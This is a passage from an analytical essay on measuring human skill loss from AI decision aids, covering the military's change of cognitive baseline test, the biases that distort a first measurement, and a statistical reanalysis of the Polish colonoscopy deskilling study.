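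*Army begins cognitive testing at Initial Entry Training* (Austin, 2024) reports that, as a result, the Army would test people when they joined and at least every three years afterwards, instead of mainly before they went overseas and after an injury. Steven Porter, who ran the Army's cognitive testing, told a conference that the tests could find changes people had not noticed in themselves (Air Force Times, *How changes in Army training could limit troop brain injuries*, 2024). By the end of May 2026, the armed forces had tested 96% of the people they considered at high risk from blasts, besides recording the 351,342 baselines from initial training.

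The expansion did not settle the Board's question. Huda's 2026 review still lists two weaknesses in ANAM. There is limited evidence that its scores reflect performance on real military tasks, and the test may become less sensitive after the initial period following an injury. The second weakness matters more when people take the test every three years than when they take it within three days of a concussion.

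On 9 June 2026 the department decided to replace ANAM with a "more modern, scalable, and operationally aligned solution", according to the memo quoted by Navy Times. According to Lee, the new test is Cognitron, which has six parts covering attention, memory and processing speed. It takes 12 to 15 minutes, and people can do it unsupervised on a phone, tablet or computer, including their own. This should remove much of the cost of supervisors and testing rooms. ANAM remains in use during the changeover, which began with troops already overseas. Under Lee's August timetable, the rest of the force would start by October, with full operation tentatively in December 2026.

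The latest published figures are from the Army. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army says nearly all soldiers have now taken new cognitive test*, reported on 30 September that 97% of soldiers had taken a "Neurocognitive Assessment Tool", and Wentling (2026), in *97% of US soldiers complete brain health assessment*, repeated the figure in October. Most of these soldiers had probably taken ANAM rather than the new test, as the first headline suggests, because "Neurocognitive Assessment Tool" is the department's general term for such tests, the Army's testing drive dates from 2024, and the new test had only a trial launch in June. If so, the Army finished collecting baselines from nearly all its soldiers just as the department was retiring the test it had used.

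### What happens to a baseline when the test changes

A soldier who took ANAM in 2025 may take Cognitron in 2028, but the difference between the two scores would be meaningless because the tasks and scoring differ, and the equipment may too. Suppose a soldier's average reaction time is 260 milliseconds on a testing-room computer, and a phone takes an extra 40 milliseconds to register a touch. On the phone, the soldier would seem to have slowed to 300 milliseconds without having changed. Lee says the new system corrects for hardware delays, but asking people to use the same device each time would still be a sensible precaution.

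Linking converts scores from one test to the scale of another. The simplest method matches the averages and standard deviations:

equivalent new score = M_new + S_new × (old score − M_old) / S_old.

Suppose the old test has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the new one has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. A baseline of 110 on the old test then becomes 58 on the new one.

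The averages and standard deviations should come from the same people, or from similar groups tested at about the same time. If analysts took the old test's average from troops tested in 2015 and the new test's from troops tested in 2026, they would mistake any real difference between those troops for a difference between the tests. If reliance on AI had worsened everyone's memory between those years, the conversion would hide the decline. The best design is to have a few hundred people take both tests within a few days, with a randomly chosen half taking the old test first.

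Even a perfect conversion of scales cannot make two tests measure the same abilities. Suppose each test has a reliability of 0.70, and the abilities they measure have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation between their scores will then be 0.80 × 0.70, or 0.56. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, these are the consequences for one person:

| | Same test twice | Old test, then new test |
|---|---|---|
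| Correlation between scores | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Standard error of the difference | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| Shortfall needed for a flag at the 90% level | 12.7 | 15.4 |
| Chance of flagging a true loss of 10 points | 36% | 28% |

If the correlation between the tests were below 0.5, subtracting the converted baseline would give a noisier result than ignoring it and using a norm. Lee expects to be able to use old ANAM results both for norms and for comparing individuals, but the second use depends on how strongly the two tests correlate. Changing tests would affect group averages much less. If 200 people took both tests, the standard error of the estimated difference between the test averages would be only about 0.7 points.

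If people took both tests during the changeover, each would also get a new baseline while the old one was still recent. For someone whose ability has changed since taking ANAM, a first Cognitron score cannot replace the ANAM score, because it would set the changed level as their baseline.

An organisation that tests its staff on samples of their work will eventually have to change the test too, for example when satellite photographs become sharper. Keeping some of the old photographs in every version can make it easier to link scores between versions, as long as analysts don't learn the answers.

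### What carries over to AI decision aids

The disagreement between baselines and norms would also arise with AI decision aids. The military's experience also suggests checking a test's reliability before buying it in bulk and making the scores easy to retrieve. An organisation should decide in advance who will take the follow-up test, so that it doesn't collect 20 baselines for every one it uses.

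A concussion happens on a particular day, so clinicians know whom to test and when, and they can look for a sudden drop followed by recovery, which usually takes a week or two. Any skill lost through using an AI decision aid would probably fade over months, with no event to prompt a retest. The organisation has to schedule follow-ups in advance, and by the time of each one, people will also have aged, changed jobs or had more training. Repeated blast exposure is a closer comparison because its effects also build up gradually. But some soldiers fire artillery every week and others hardly ever do, whereas an AI tool may reach everyone in a unit within a few months.

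Population norms are less useful for measuring a tool's effects when nearly everyone uses it. The Board wanted the military to keep its norms up to date, and *Automated Neuropsychological Assessment Metrics (v4) Military Battery* (2020) provided newer ones. Updated norms make sense for detecting a concussion, because most people in the reference group don't have one. But if AI lowered everybody's score by five points, norms based on current users would also fall by five points, and nobody would appear to have declined. An organisation studying AI should keep its old norms alongside the new ones.

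The military's archive could be valuable because there may be few other records of so many adults' cognitive performance from before chatbots became common. Austin reports that it held more than 3.4 million assessments by August 2024, over half of them from before the middle of 2015. The Board recommended giving civilian researchers access to a version without names. Old and new averages could differ for many reasons besides AI, including changes in recruitment.

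Baselines taken now are more likely than older ones to reflect prior AI use. Just Security notes that many Americans already use AI at work and that children increasingly encounter it at school. A recruit tested in 2026 may have used chatbots for years. The recruit's score can still serve as a baseline for a particular tool, such as Maven, but not for AI in general.

One advantage of widespread use is that an organisation can estimate the average effect without testing everyone. The military needs a baseline from each soldier because it can't predict who will be injured. An agency giving a tool to 10,000 analysts could randomly choose 500 and test them before and after they start using it. On a test where the standard error of an individual's change is 7.7 points, the standard error of the group's average change would be about 0.3 points. At ANAM's price of $27 a test, the 1,000 tests would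 cost $27,000, though a test based on real photographs would cost more. The agency would still need a comparison group to show that the tool had caused the change. It would also have no baseline for the other 9,500 analysts if it later became worried about one of them.

The content of the military's tests transfers less well to AI decision aids. Researchers often focus on reaction time because concussion tends to slow it, but there is little reason to expect that using a polyp detector or a targeting system would. Pfaff (2026) explains in *Fighting with Data* that AI-enabled command systems instead take over much of the work of sorting data, spotting anomalies, connecting signals and proposing explanations.

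Giordano (2026), in *Beyond Cognitive Screening*, likewise argues that computerised tests alone don't adequately capture abilities such as adaptive decision-making. Giordano proposes adding brain scans, blood markers and wearable sensors to the baseline. These might reveal an injury before it affects behaviour, but they would be a poor way to measure deskilling, since a brain scan resembles an intelligence analyst's job even less than a reaction-time test does. Testing analysts on old intelligence reports with known outcomes would be cheaper and more informative.

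## Why a first measurement can misstate ability

Even a test built from real intelligence reports will give a poor baseline if analysts take it after a night shift, have already spent a year using chatbots for this kind of work, or have a reason to do badly. These problems often shift everyone's scores in the same direction, so testing more people doesn't remove the error.

Let *b*₀ be the amount by which the baseline overstates a person's usual unaided ability, and *b*₁ the amount by which the retest does. Then

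measured change = true change + (*b*₁ − *b*₀).

If an exhausted analyst scores 5 points too low at the baseline, *b*₀ is −5. A year later, the same analyst could be well rested, have lost 5 points of skill, and still get the same score. If the analyst were equally exhausted both times, the two errors would cancel and the scores would show the loss correctly. The table assumes that each problem affected only the baseline.

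| Problem at the baseline | Baseline score | Effect on the later comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI use had already weakened skill | Below the level before any AI | Misses part of the loss |
| Earlier AI use had already taught people something | Above the level before any AI | Misses part of the gain |
| People secretly used AI during the test | Too high | Exaggerates loss |
| Those least able to work without AI refused to take part | Group average too high | Exaggerates loss if they take the retest |
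| People were still learning the job | Correct, but soon out of date | Hides slower learning |
| Fatigue, illness or stress | Too low | Hides loss |
| A refresher course just beforehand | Temporarily high | Exaggerates loss |
| Deliberate or careless underperformance | Too low | Hides loss |
| Extra effort because someone was watching | Too high | Exaggerates loss |

### Staff who already use AI

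Few organisations can still find staff who have never used AI. Fan combined usage data from one company's AI assistant with the education requirements of 670 US occupations. Of the occupations that need at least a bachelor's degree, 70–72% showed some use, though the share of workers could be much lower or higher. If the title of Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* is right, nearly all software developers use AI coding tools. A hospital or an intelligence unit can't learn from either figure how many of its own people have used AI for the task it wants to test, so it will have to ask them.

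A baseline from someone who already uses AI can be perfectly accurate about their ability that day. The difficulty is that it comes partway through the change. Let P be the person's unaided ability before they used any AI, and K₀ and K₁ their unaided ability at the baseline and the retest, as before. Then

K₁ − P = (K₁ − K₀) + (K₀ − P),

and the organisation observes only the first bracket. If skill fades quickly at first and then levels off, most of the loss may be in the second. Suppose a person has lost 12(1 − e^(−*t*/6)) points after *t* months of use. Someone who takes the baseline after six months has already lost 7.6 points, and by the retest a year later has lost 11.4. The measured loss is 3.8 points, a third of the total. Nobody knows whether real losses follow such a curve, but a small measured change among people with prior exposure is weak evidence that AI has done little to their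 skill.

The first measurement may be enough for judging one new tool, but the organisation needs to define "unaided" and use the same definition for the baseline and the retest. For example, an image analyst may already have older software that highlights differences between two photographs. If the software is on for the baseline but off for the retest, the analyst will seem to have lost skill.

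A short questionnaire can record prior use. For each sub-task in the test, it should ask:

- which AI tools and older automation the person has used, and since when;
- how often they used them in the past month;
- whether they usually asked for an answer, or for hints, explanations or a check of their own work;
- when they last did the sub-task without any such help.

The third question matters because, as Fan notes, the harm that Liu and colleagues found was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Staff who have broken company rules by using a chatbot will hide it unless the organisation promises not to punish them. Usage logs can supplement the answers, but they usually omit personal accounts. None of the usage data that Fan reviewed records how much the user already knew, so an expert who delegates a report they could have written looks the same as a novice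 who could not have written it. Fan therefore recommends testing people's starting ability directly.

A baseline taken after people have started using AI can still reveal further change. Together with the questionnaire, it can also show whether people who have used AI longer do worse, though the groups may have differed from the start, as with the long-haul and short-haul pilots. If scores rise after several weeks without AI by more than practice on the test would explain, some of the earlier loss was probably temporary.

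### People who will not work without AI

Some people now refuse to do their work unaided, even for pay. The AI evaluation group METR (2026) encountered this when it tried to repeat its experiment from the first half of 2025, which had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In the new study, begun in August 2025, 57 developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

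METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers had declined to take part rather than work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed, but METR thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI. It thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, and expects it to get worse as AI improves.

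In METR's study, the missing people and tasks probably made AI look less useful than it is. In a baseline of unaided work, the same gaps would make people look more capable than they are. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks, of which 16 would take 5 hours each unaided and 4 would take 20 hours each. The true average is 8 hours, but if the developer leaves out the four long tasks, the recorded average is 5.

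Refusals have a similar effect. Suppose 30 of a unit's 100 staff depend heavily on AI and would average 60 without it, while the other 70 would average 75. If the 30 refuse the baseline test, the unit records an average of 75. If everyone takes a compulsory test a year later, the average will be 70.5, and the unit will seem to have lost 4.5 points although nobody's ability has changed. Comparing only people who took both tests removes that error, but leaves out the 30 people the unit has most reason to worry about.

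METR is considering shorter and more intense experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks chosen by the researchers. These changes suit a baseline well, since few people will object to working without AI for two paid hours. METR also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to take part. An employer can require staff to attend the test, though it can't make them try hard. The employer should at least record who declined and how much AI they had been using.

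### People who are still learning the job

A trainee who learns less than usual can still beat the baseline, as explained earlier, and a learning curve shows how large the hidden shortfall can be. Suppose that with ordinary training, an analyst's unaided score after *t* months in the job is

90 − 40e^(−*t*/12).

The score starts at 50, rises quickly and then levels off just below 90. Now suppose that a decision aid takes away no existing skill but halves the rate at which people close the remaining gap to 90. These are the results for three analysts who take the baseline at different stages and an unaided retest a year later:

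| Months in the job at baseline | Baseline | Retest after ordinary training | Retest after a year with the tool | Change from baseline | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.8 | 78.5 | 71.1 | +12.3 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 81.1 | +5.8 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 89.8 | +0.1 | 0.1 |

The newest analyst has both the largest gain and the largest shortfall. A manager who ranked staff by improvement would conclude that the tool suited novices best.

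Two tests before deployment would show that the novice was improving, but not how fast the improvement would have slowed. If the newest analyst had scored 50 on the first day and 58.8 after three months, a straight line through those scores would predict 94 at the retest, more than anyone in this example can reach. Even an analyst who had learned normally would seem almost 16 points behind. Scores from earlier trainees at the same stage are a better guide, provided that they took the same test and had similar training. An organisation that expects to keep hiring should test its trainees at several stages before the tool arrives, because the next group will have no unaided predecessors to compare with.

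In sports medicine, critics of concussion baselines argue that a teenager's score is out of date after a year because the brain is still developing. *Athletes' optimal brain care at risk* disputes this and recommends a new baseline every year from the age of 10 to 12, interpreted by a neuropsychologist alongside norms. Replacing the baseline every year makes sense for a sudden injury, but an organisation that did so while staff used an AI tool could miss a slow decline. Someone who lost 3 points a year would never be more than about 3 points below the latest baseline, but after three years would be 9 below the first. The organisation can test people every year as long as it keeps the original scores.

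### Fatigue, stress and recent training

Temporary problems at the baseline make later results look too good. The military takes many of its baselines during initial training, when recruits may be short of sleep and under stress. In a hospital, the weeks before a new system goes live may be unusually busy. *Invalid Performance and the ImPACT* (2013), a study of college football players, recommends a quiet room without phones, small groups, trained supervisors, and a note of anyone who is ill, tired or stressed. People with suspect scores should repeat the test after at least 24 to 48 hours.

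A recent refresher course can inflate the baseline. Suppose an image analyst usually scores 70, takes a course that temporarily adds 6 points, and is tested the following week. If the benefit has worn off a year later, the analyst will score 70 again and seem to have lost 6 points to the tool. Training between the baseline and deployment can also distort the comparison. A hospital introducing a polyp detector may first show its doctors hundreds of pictures of polyps, and they may learn more from the pictures than from the detector. Testing before the course and again a few weeks after it would help separate the effect of training from that of the tool. If there is time for only one baseline, it should come after the course and any quick forgetting, but before anyone starts using the tool.

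### Deliberate underperformance and low effort

Athletes sometimes deliberately score low on a baseline concussion test, which is called sandbagging. After a blow to the head, a low baseline makes a poor score look normal, so the athlete can return to play sooner. Office workers and soldiers might also deliberately score low on a first measurement if they expected to get in trouble for a later decline in their unaided performance.

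How often this happens is uncertain, because researchers can count suspicious scores but can't tell what people intended. Petrossian, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder as a Mediating Variable for Invalid Baseline Profiles*, analysed 39,140 college athletes and US military cadets who took ImPACT, one of the commercial concussion tests described earlier. Nelson, Pfaller and colleagues (2015), in *Rates and Predictors of Invalid Baseline Test Performance*, gave 2,063 school and college athletes two of three tests each. Before testing, an examiner told each person individually why effort mattered. *Experiences of Adversity and Validity of Baseline Concussion Testing* (2024) covers 6,495 young athletes in Ohio.

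| Study | Test | Baselines flagged as suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Petrossian and colleagues | ImPACT | 1.7% |
| Nelson and colleagues | ImPACT | 2.7% |
| Nelson and colleagues | ANAM | 10.7% |
| Nelson and colleagues | Axon | 11.3% |
| *Experiences of Adversity and Validity of Baseline Concussion Testing* | ImPACT | 6.7% |
| *Invalid Performance and the ImPACT* | ImPACT, with extra criteria | 27.9% |

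The rates depend heavily on the criteria. The football study's high figure comes mostly from extra cut-offs for sandbagging, which flag low memory scores and slow reactions. Those cut-offs flagged 23.9% of the baselines, while ImPACT's ordinary checks flagged 10.4%. Nobody had shown that the flagged players were underperforming on purpose. When Nelson and colleagues added a separate test designed to detect poor effort, only 1.8% of athletes failed it, and the concussion tests had often not flagged those athletes.

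Many flags have innocent causes. Petrossian and colleagues list misread instructions, fatigue, horseplay and confusing left with right. In their sample, people diagnosed with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder had 57% lower odds of a valid baseline. In the Ohio study, the odds of a valid baseline were half as high for young people who had been poor only in adolescence as for those who had never been poor. An organisation that discarded flagged scores would exclude some slower but honest staff, and its average baseline would be too high.

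Experiments that tell some people to underperform give a better idea of how well the checks work. Raab, Peak and Knoderer (2019), in *Half of Purposeful Baseline Sandbaggers Undetected by ImPACT's Embedded Invalidity Indicators*, randomly assigned 77 people to take the test normally or to underperform. The built-in checks caught 20 of the 40 people told to underperform and flagged none of the other 37. Schatz and Glatts (2013), in *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT*, found higher detection rates. The automatic checks caught 60% of uncoached fakers and 75% of those coached on how to fake a low score, and additional indicators within the test raised these rates to 95% and 100%. But stricter indicators can also flag more people who are trying honestly, as the football study suggests.

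ImPACT's checks flagged 1.7% of the athletes and cadets in Petrossian's sample. If the checks catch half of all sandbaggers, as Raab and colleagues found, then at most 3.4% of the sample were sandbagging. The true share could be higher if real sandbaggers are subtler than those in Raab's experiment, 65% of whom had at least one score in the bottom 1% of the population. An analyst who only wanted some protection against a bad retest could deliberately miss a few more vehicles than usual, and a check would be unlikely to detect it.

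The photograph test should include a few vehicles so obvious that anyone who is trying will find them. An analyst who misses several of these but finds well-hidden ones, or who answers in two seconds when most people need thirty, may not have been trying. The test supervisor should look at such results the same day, while the analyst can still repeat the test. According to a survey cited in the football study, only about half of the athletic trainers who used computerised baselines checked whether the scores were valid.

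Explaining the purpose of the test may not be enough. The football players watched a video about concussion and discussed why baselines matter, but the rate of suspect scores hardly changed. Retesting looked more promising. Of the eight players with the most flags, seven did better the second time, and five had no flags. Some of that improvement is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked the eight worst results, and without a comparison group they couldn't tell how much. Still, a retest takes little effort and gives a tired or confused person a second chance.

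People can also underperform because they do not care about the test. If the baseline is a chore and the retest affects their careers, they will try harder the second time, and the extra effort will hide a loss of skill. The reverse can happen when senior managers take an interest in a new research project. People take unusual care over the baseline, then treat the third or fourth test as routine, so they appear to have lost skill. Comparisons between a supervised baseline and later results from ordinary work are especially prone to this error.

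### Group and unsupervised testing

Testing people in groups is cheaper than testing them one at a time, but it may lower their scores. *Group versus individual administration affects baseline neurocognitive test performance* (2011) compared high-school athletes who took the ImPACT test in groups at school with others who took it individually. The individual tests took place at a private clinic, according to *Administering neurocognitive baseline tests in a group could skew results* (Becker's Spine Review). The athletes tested in groups did worse on memory, speed and reaction time, and more of their baselines were invalid. But the athletes tested at the clinic may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the test setting.

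A crossover study avoids that problem by testing the same people in both settings. *Comparison of Cognitive Performance on the Cogstate Brief Battery*, which the test's maker hosts on its website, describes young adults who took the test under individual supervision and also either in a group or alone without supervision. Their scores did not differ significantly between settings, and the differences between supervised and unsupervised tests were about 0.1 standard deviations.

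A difference that small hardly matters for one person, because it is 1 point on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, and the standard error of an individual's change in the earlier example was 7.7. In a group of 400, however, the standard error of the average change is less than 0.4 points, so moving everyone from a supervised room to their own phones could produce a false but statistically significant change. The safest policy is to use the same setting for the baseline and the retest. The Defense Health Board recommended a study of how the military's group sessions affected ANAM scores, and the change to a test that people can take unsupervised makes the question more pressing.

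For job samples, the greater danger of unsupervised testing is that people may use AI. A reaction-time test leaves little time to consult a chatbot, but an analyst judging an old intelligence report at home could paste it into one. If the retest were supervised, the analyst would appear to have lost skill because the first score included the chatbot's help.

### Career consequences and confidentiality

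How people distort their scores depends on how they expect the scores to be used. If managers punish low scores, staff will rehearse for the baseline, take extra care or cheat, and the baseline will be too high. If managers punish declines, a low baseline is safer. With the less reliable test in the earlier example, the organisation flags anyone whose score drops by 9.7 points, so an analyst who deliberately scores 8 points low at the baseline can fall 17.7 points below an honest score before being flagged. Staff who want the new tool also have a reason to do badly, since poor unaided results strengthen the case for buying it, while those who fear it will replace them have a reason to do well.

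Giordano argues that troops must be confident that data about their brains will not lead to "discrimination, career limitation, administrative action, or unwarranted surveillance", and sets out five protections:

1. The data should have the same cybersecurity as other highly sensitive medical information.
2. Clear rules should establish who owns them, who may see them and for what purposes.
3. Records should show how each result came about, including any changes to the algorithms.
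4. Any AI that interprets the data should be transparent, open to audit, clinically validated and regularly checked for bias.
5. People should oversee the use of AI in any important decision about medical care, assignment, promotion or retention.

The fifth protection only requires human oversight when AI is involved, so it would not keep test results out of promotion decisions. Giordano also wants baselines to help decide what training and jobs people get, and wearable sensors to measure the readiness of individuals and units. A soldier who read the whole proposal could reasonably conclude that a poor score might affect their career, however well the military protected the data from hackers.

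Fan proposes stricter rules for research on students. A research team would control the measurements, rather than the teachers who give grades. Students could opt out without academic penalty, and nobody would use the classifications for important decisions about an individual. These rules remove much of the reason to distort a score. But the students most worried about their ability may be the most likely to opt out, which would make the average score too high.

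Managers have good reasons to want individual results. A commander will not want an analyst who can no longer find missile launchers unaided to be on duty when the network fails, and a hospital has a duty to patients if a doctor misses most polyps. If results were completely confidential, people would stay in dangerous jobs that someone knew they couldn't do. But giving managers unrestricted access would encourage staff to manipulate the scores, and the commander would then be acting on bad information.

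An organisation can reduce the conflict by running two tests. One is an open check against a minimum standard, and everyone knows that failing it means retraining or different duties. The other is a confidential baseline, held by a research or medical team that gives each person their own result and managers only group results. If the team needs an exception to confidentiality for dangerously low scores, it should announce the threshold and the consequence before anyone takes the test. Staff will have less reason to cheat if the consequence is paid time to practise.

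Group results can still reveal individual scores in a small unit. If five analysts average 70, and the four who remain after one leaves average 75, anyone can work out that the one who left scored 50. The research team should set a minimum group size for the results it releases, and avoid publishing averages for two groups that differ by only one person.

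## Before-and-after comparisons at work: the Polish colonoscopy study

Records of ordinary work avoid some of the problems with tests, because nobody can rehearse for a baseline, or fail it on purpose, if researchers assemble it later from old files. But a test can keep the mix of cases and the conditions the same each time. In ordinary work these change from month to month, which can look like a gain or loss of skill. The dispute about the Polish colonoscopy study, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, centres on such changes.

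### What the researchers compared

Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced a polyp detector made by Olympus in late 2021, as part of a trial called ACCEPT. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, explains that the centres then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without the detector according to the date of the examination. The doctors therefore kept doing some colonoscopies without the detector, which few organisations arrange, and Budzyń and colleagues could compare these with the doctors' work before it was introduced.

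The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so any loss of skill would be deskilling rather than never-skilling. The researchers left out patients with inflammatory bowel disease, previous bowel surgery or an already known growth.

| Unaided examinations | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
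| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) |
| Women | 62% | 55% |
| Patients given sedation | 77% | 82% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A simple before-and-after comparison attributes the whole drop to the detector, including any part caused by changes in the patients or the working day.

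### Whether the patients had changed

Doctors find adenomas more often in men and in older people, so a change in case mix could have affected the result. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In the Polish researchers' statistical model, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.78 times as high for men as for women. If that ratio applied in the first period, doctors found adenomas in about 23.9% of women and 35.8% of men, because

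0.62 × 23.9% + 0.38 × 35.8% = 28.4%.

Keeping those two rates and changing only the share of women gives the rate one would expect in the second period:

0.55 × 23.9% + 0.45 × 35.8% = 29.3%.

The change in the proportion of men and women among the patients should have raised detection by almost a percentage point, so the fall to be explained is about 7 points instead of 6.

Age has a stronger effect. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.60 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. If half the patients in the first period were in the older group, the detection rates would have been about 41% for them and 16% for the others. A drop of three points in the share of older patients would then lower the overall rate by 0.7 points, enough to cancel most of the effect of having more men. To account for the whole fall, the older group would have had to shrink from half of the patients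 to about a quarter, a change too large to overlook.

The researchers' model allowed for such differences. Before any adjustment, the odds ratio comparing the second period with the first is

(145 / 503) / (226 / 569) = 0.73.

The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), which corresponds to a fall from 28.4% to 21.5%. If patients' age and sex had caused the fall, adjusting for them would have moved the ratio towards 1, but it moved slightly further away. This small shift is not evidence of a larger effect, because odds ratios tend to move away from 1 whenever a model separates groups with very different rates.

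Adjustment works only for characteristics that the researchers recorded and put in the model. Zhou lists age, sex, sedation, the centre, several characteristics of the doctor, how clean the bowel was, and whether the doctor reached the far end of it. The list does not include the reason for the colonoscopy, which can greatly affect how often doctors find polyps. In the Norwegian trial, Pedersen and colleagues found polyps of 5 millimetres or more in 55% of unaided examinations of people under surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, and in 28% of those done because of symptoms.

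If the gap were similar in Poland, the share of surveillance patients would have had to drop by more than 20 points to explain the fall. Zhou reports that the reasons for examination were broadly similar in the two periods, so no such drop occurred. There could still be smaller differences within a category, since one surveillance patient may have had five large polyps at the previous examination and another a single tiny one.

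According to Zhou, the paper also does not make clear whether the centres randomly assigned all the patients in the later unaided group. If doctors examined some of them without the detector for other reasons, such as a patient's refusal to join the trial, those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in unrecorded ways. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains despite the adjustment.

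### Workload, season and inspection time

Venet Osmani, the professor of clinical AI who raised the workload objection, also says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that new technology often brings new ways of organising work, which the researchers did not measure. Another commentator there, Allan Tucker, mentions major changes to the endoscopy department in the middle of the study.

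Osmani pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 when aided ones are included. For the average doctor, that was a rise from about 42 in three months to 73, or from roughly three a week to between five and six. Neither figure looks exhausting, but they don't show how busy the doctors were, because they cover only the colonoscopies that qualified for the study. The doctors may have done many other procedures, and the increase may partly reflect which examinations the centres included.

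Appointment records could help show whether workload caused the fall. If it did, the same doctor should find fewer adenomas on busy days than on quiet ones within the same three months. An organisation planning a baseline should therefore save the number of cases each person handled each day, along with the results.

The researchers also compared autumn with winter, since the examinations ran from September 2021 to March 2022. Patients may put off routine appointments around the holidays, and winter illness can leave a clinic short of staff. Looking at the same months a year earlier would help. If the rate had also dropped by four points between autumn and winter that year, only two of the six points could be due to the detector.

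A longer baseline would also show whether the detection rate was already falling when the detector was introduced. Two three-month averages can't distinguish a sudden drop in December from a gradual decline since September. Splitting this baseline by month would not have helped much, because each month had only about 265 examinations and a margin of error of more than 5 percentage points either way. A year or two of earlier records would be much more useful, and many clinics already have them.

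Zhou's main complaint about missing data concerns withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel lining while pulling the colonoscope back. Doctors who hurry tend to find less. Shorter inspections after deployment would explain how detection fell but not why the doctors were hurrying. They might have had a crowded schedule, or they might have grown used to quick inspections with the detector and kept the habit when working without it. In the second case, adjusting for inspection time would remove part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

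Inspection time is also hard to measure fairly. Removing a polyp takes time, so finding one lengthens the examination. Pedersen and colleagues had usable times only for patients from whom the doctor took no tissue, and they left inspection time out of their models.

### Three results that complicate the deskilling explanation

The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations (186 of 734) on the days when they used the detector, according to The Hospitalist. That is lower than the 28.4% found without help a few months earlier. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which detectors multiplied the detection rate by 1.21. If nothing else had changed, the expected rate with the detector would have been about 34%, which is the earlier unaided rate multiplied by 1.21. Multiplying the later unaided rate by 1.21 gives 27%, much closer to the actual result.

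Something seems to have lowered detection in both aided and unaided examinations. Different patients or a busier clinic would do that. A loss of skill could too, since a doctor using the detector still has to point the camera at the polyp and decide whether the green box is right. But as explained earlier, a good detector makes up for much of a decline in a doctor's ability to recognise polyps on the screen, so if only that ability had declined, the aided rate should have been higher than it was.

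This result favours a change of period over a loss of skill, though not strongly. The 95% confidence interval for the aided rate runs from about 22% to 28.5%. Detectors also don't always help in ordinary practice. At Zhou's hospital, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with a detector and 41.8% without. If the Polish detector added almost nothing, the aided rate would fall with the doctors' unaided performance, whatever had lowered it.

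Critics also point out that two secondary measures did not fall significantly: the number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones that are most likely to become cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes these results as hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill.

The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about a fifth, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The fall was not statistically significant (P = 0.071), but this is a weak objection because a few patients have many adenomas, which makes this measure noisier than the detection rate.

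The average number of adenomas found in patients with at least one is harder to explain as a loss of skill. The Hospitalist gives this average as 1.91 before and 1.92 after. If doctors had become worse at spotting every adenoma, they should also have missed more second and third adenomas in patients who had several. Under a negative binomial distribution, a standard model for such counts, a uniform loss big enough to reduce the detection rate to 22.4% would also have reduced this average to about 1.6.

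If fewer of the later patients had any adenomas, the detection rate would fall and that average could easily stay the same. But the same pattern would appear if doctors worked as well as ever in most examinations and lost concentration throughout a few others. Finding one adenoma may also make a doctor look harder for the next.

However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that the later patients were not healthier. If they had been, doctors would probably have found fewer advanced adenomas as well as fewer small ones. Less careful searching would mostly make doctors miss small, inconspicuous growths, which are also the ones a detector helps most with. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which the extra adenomas found with a detector were mainly smaller than 10 millimetres.

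Doctors found too few advanced adenomas to establish whether the detection rate for them changed. They found about 49 in the first period and 41 in the second, and the confidence interval for the difference includes a fall of almost half. They found even fewer cancers.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Detection rates need large samples because each examination contributes only a yes or a no. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true rates before and after. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, researchers need about

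*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

examinations in each period. These are the results for a starting rate of 28.4%:

| True fall | Later rate | Examinations needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 25.4% | 3,430 |
| 6 points | 22.4% | 820 |
| 10 points | 18.4% | 280 |
| 14.2 points (half) | 14.2% | 130 |

Detecting a fall half as large requires roughly four times as many examinations. With 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 648 after, the Polish study had about a 74% chance of detecting a true fall of six percentage points, which is reasonable for a whole group of doctors.

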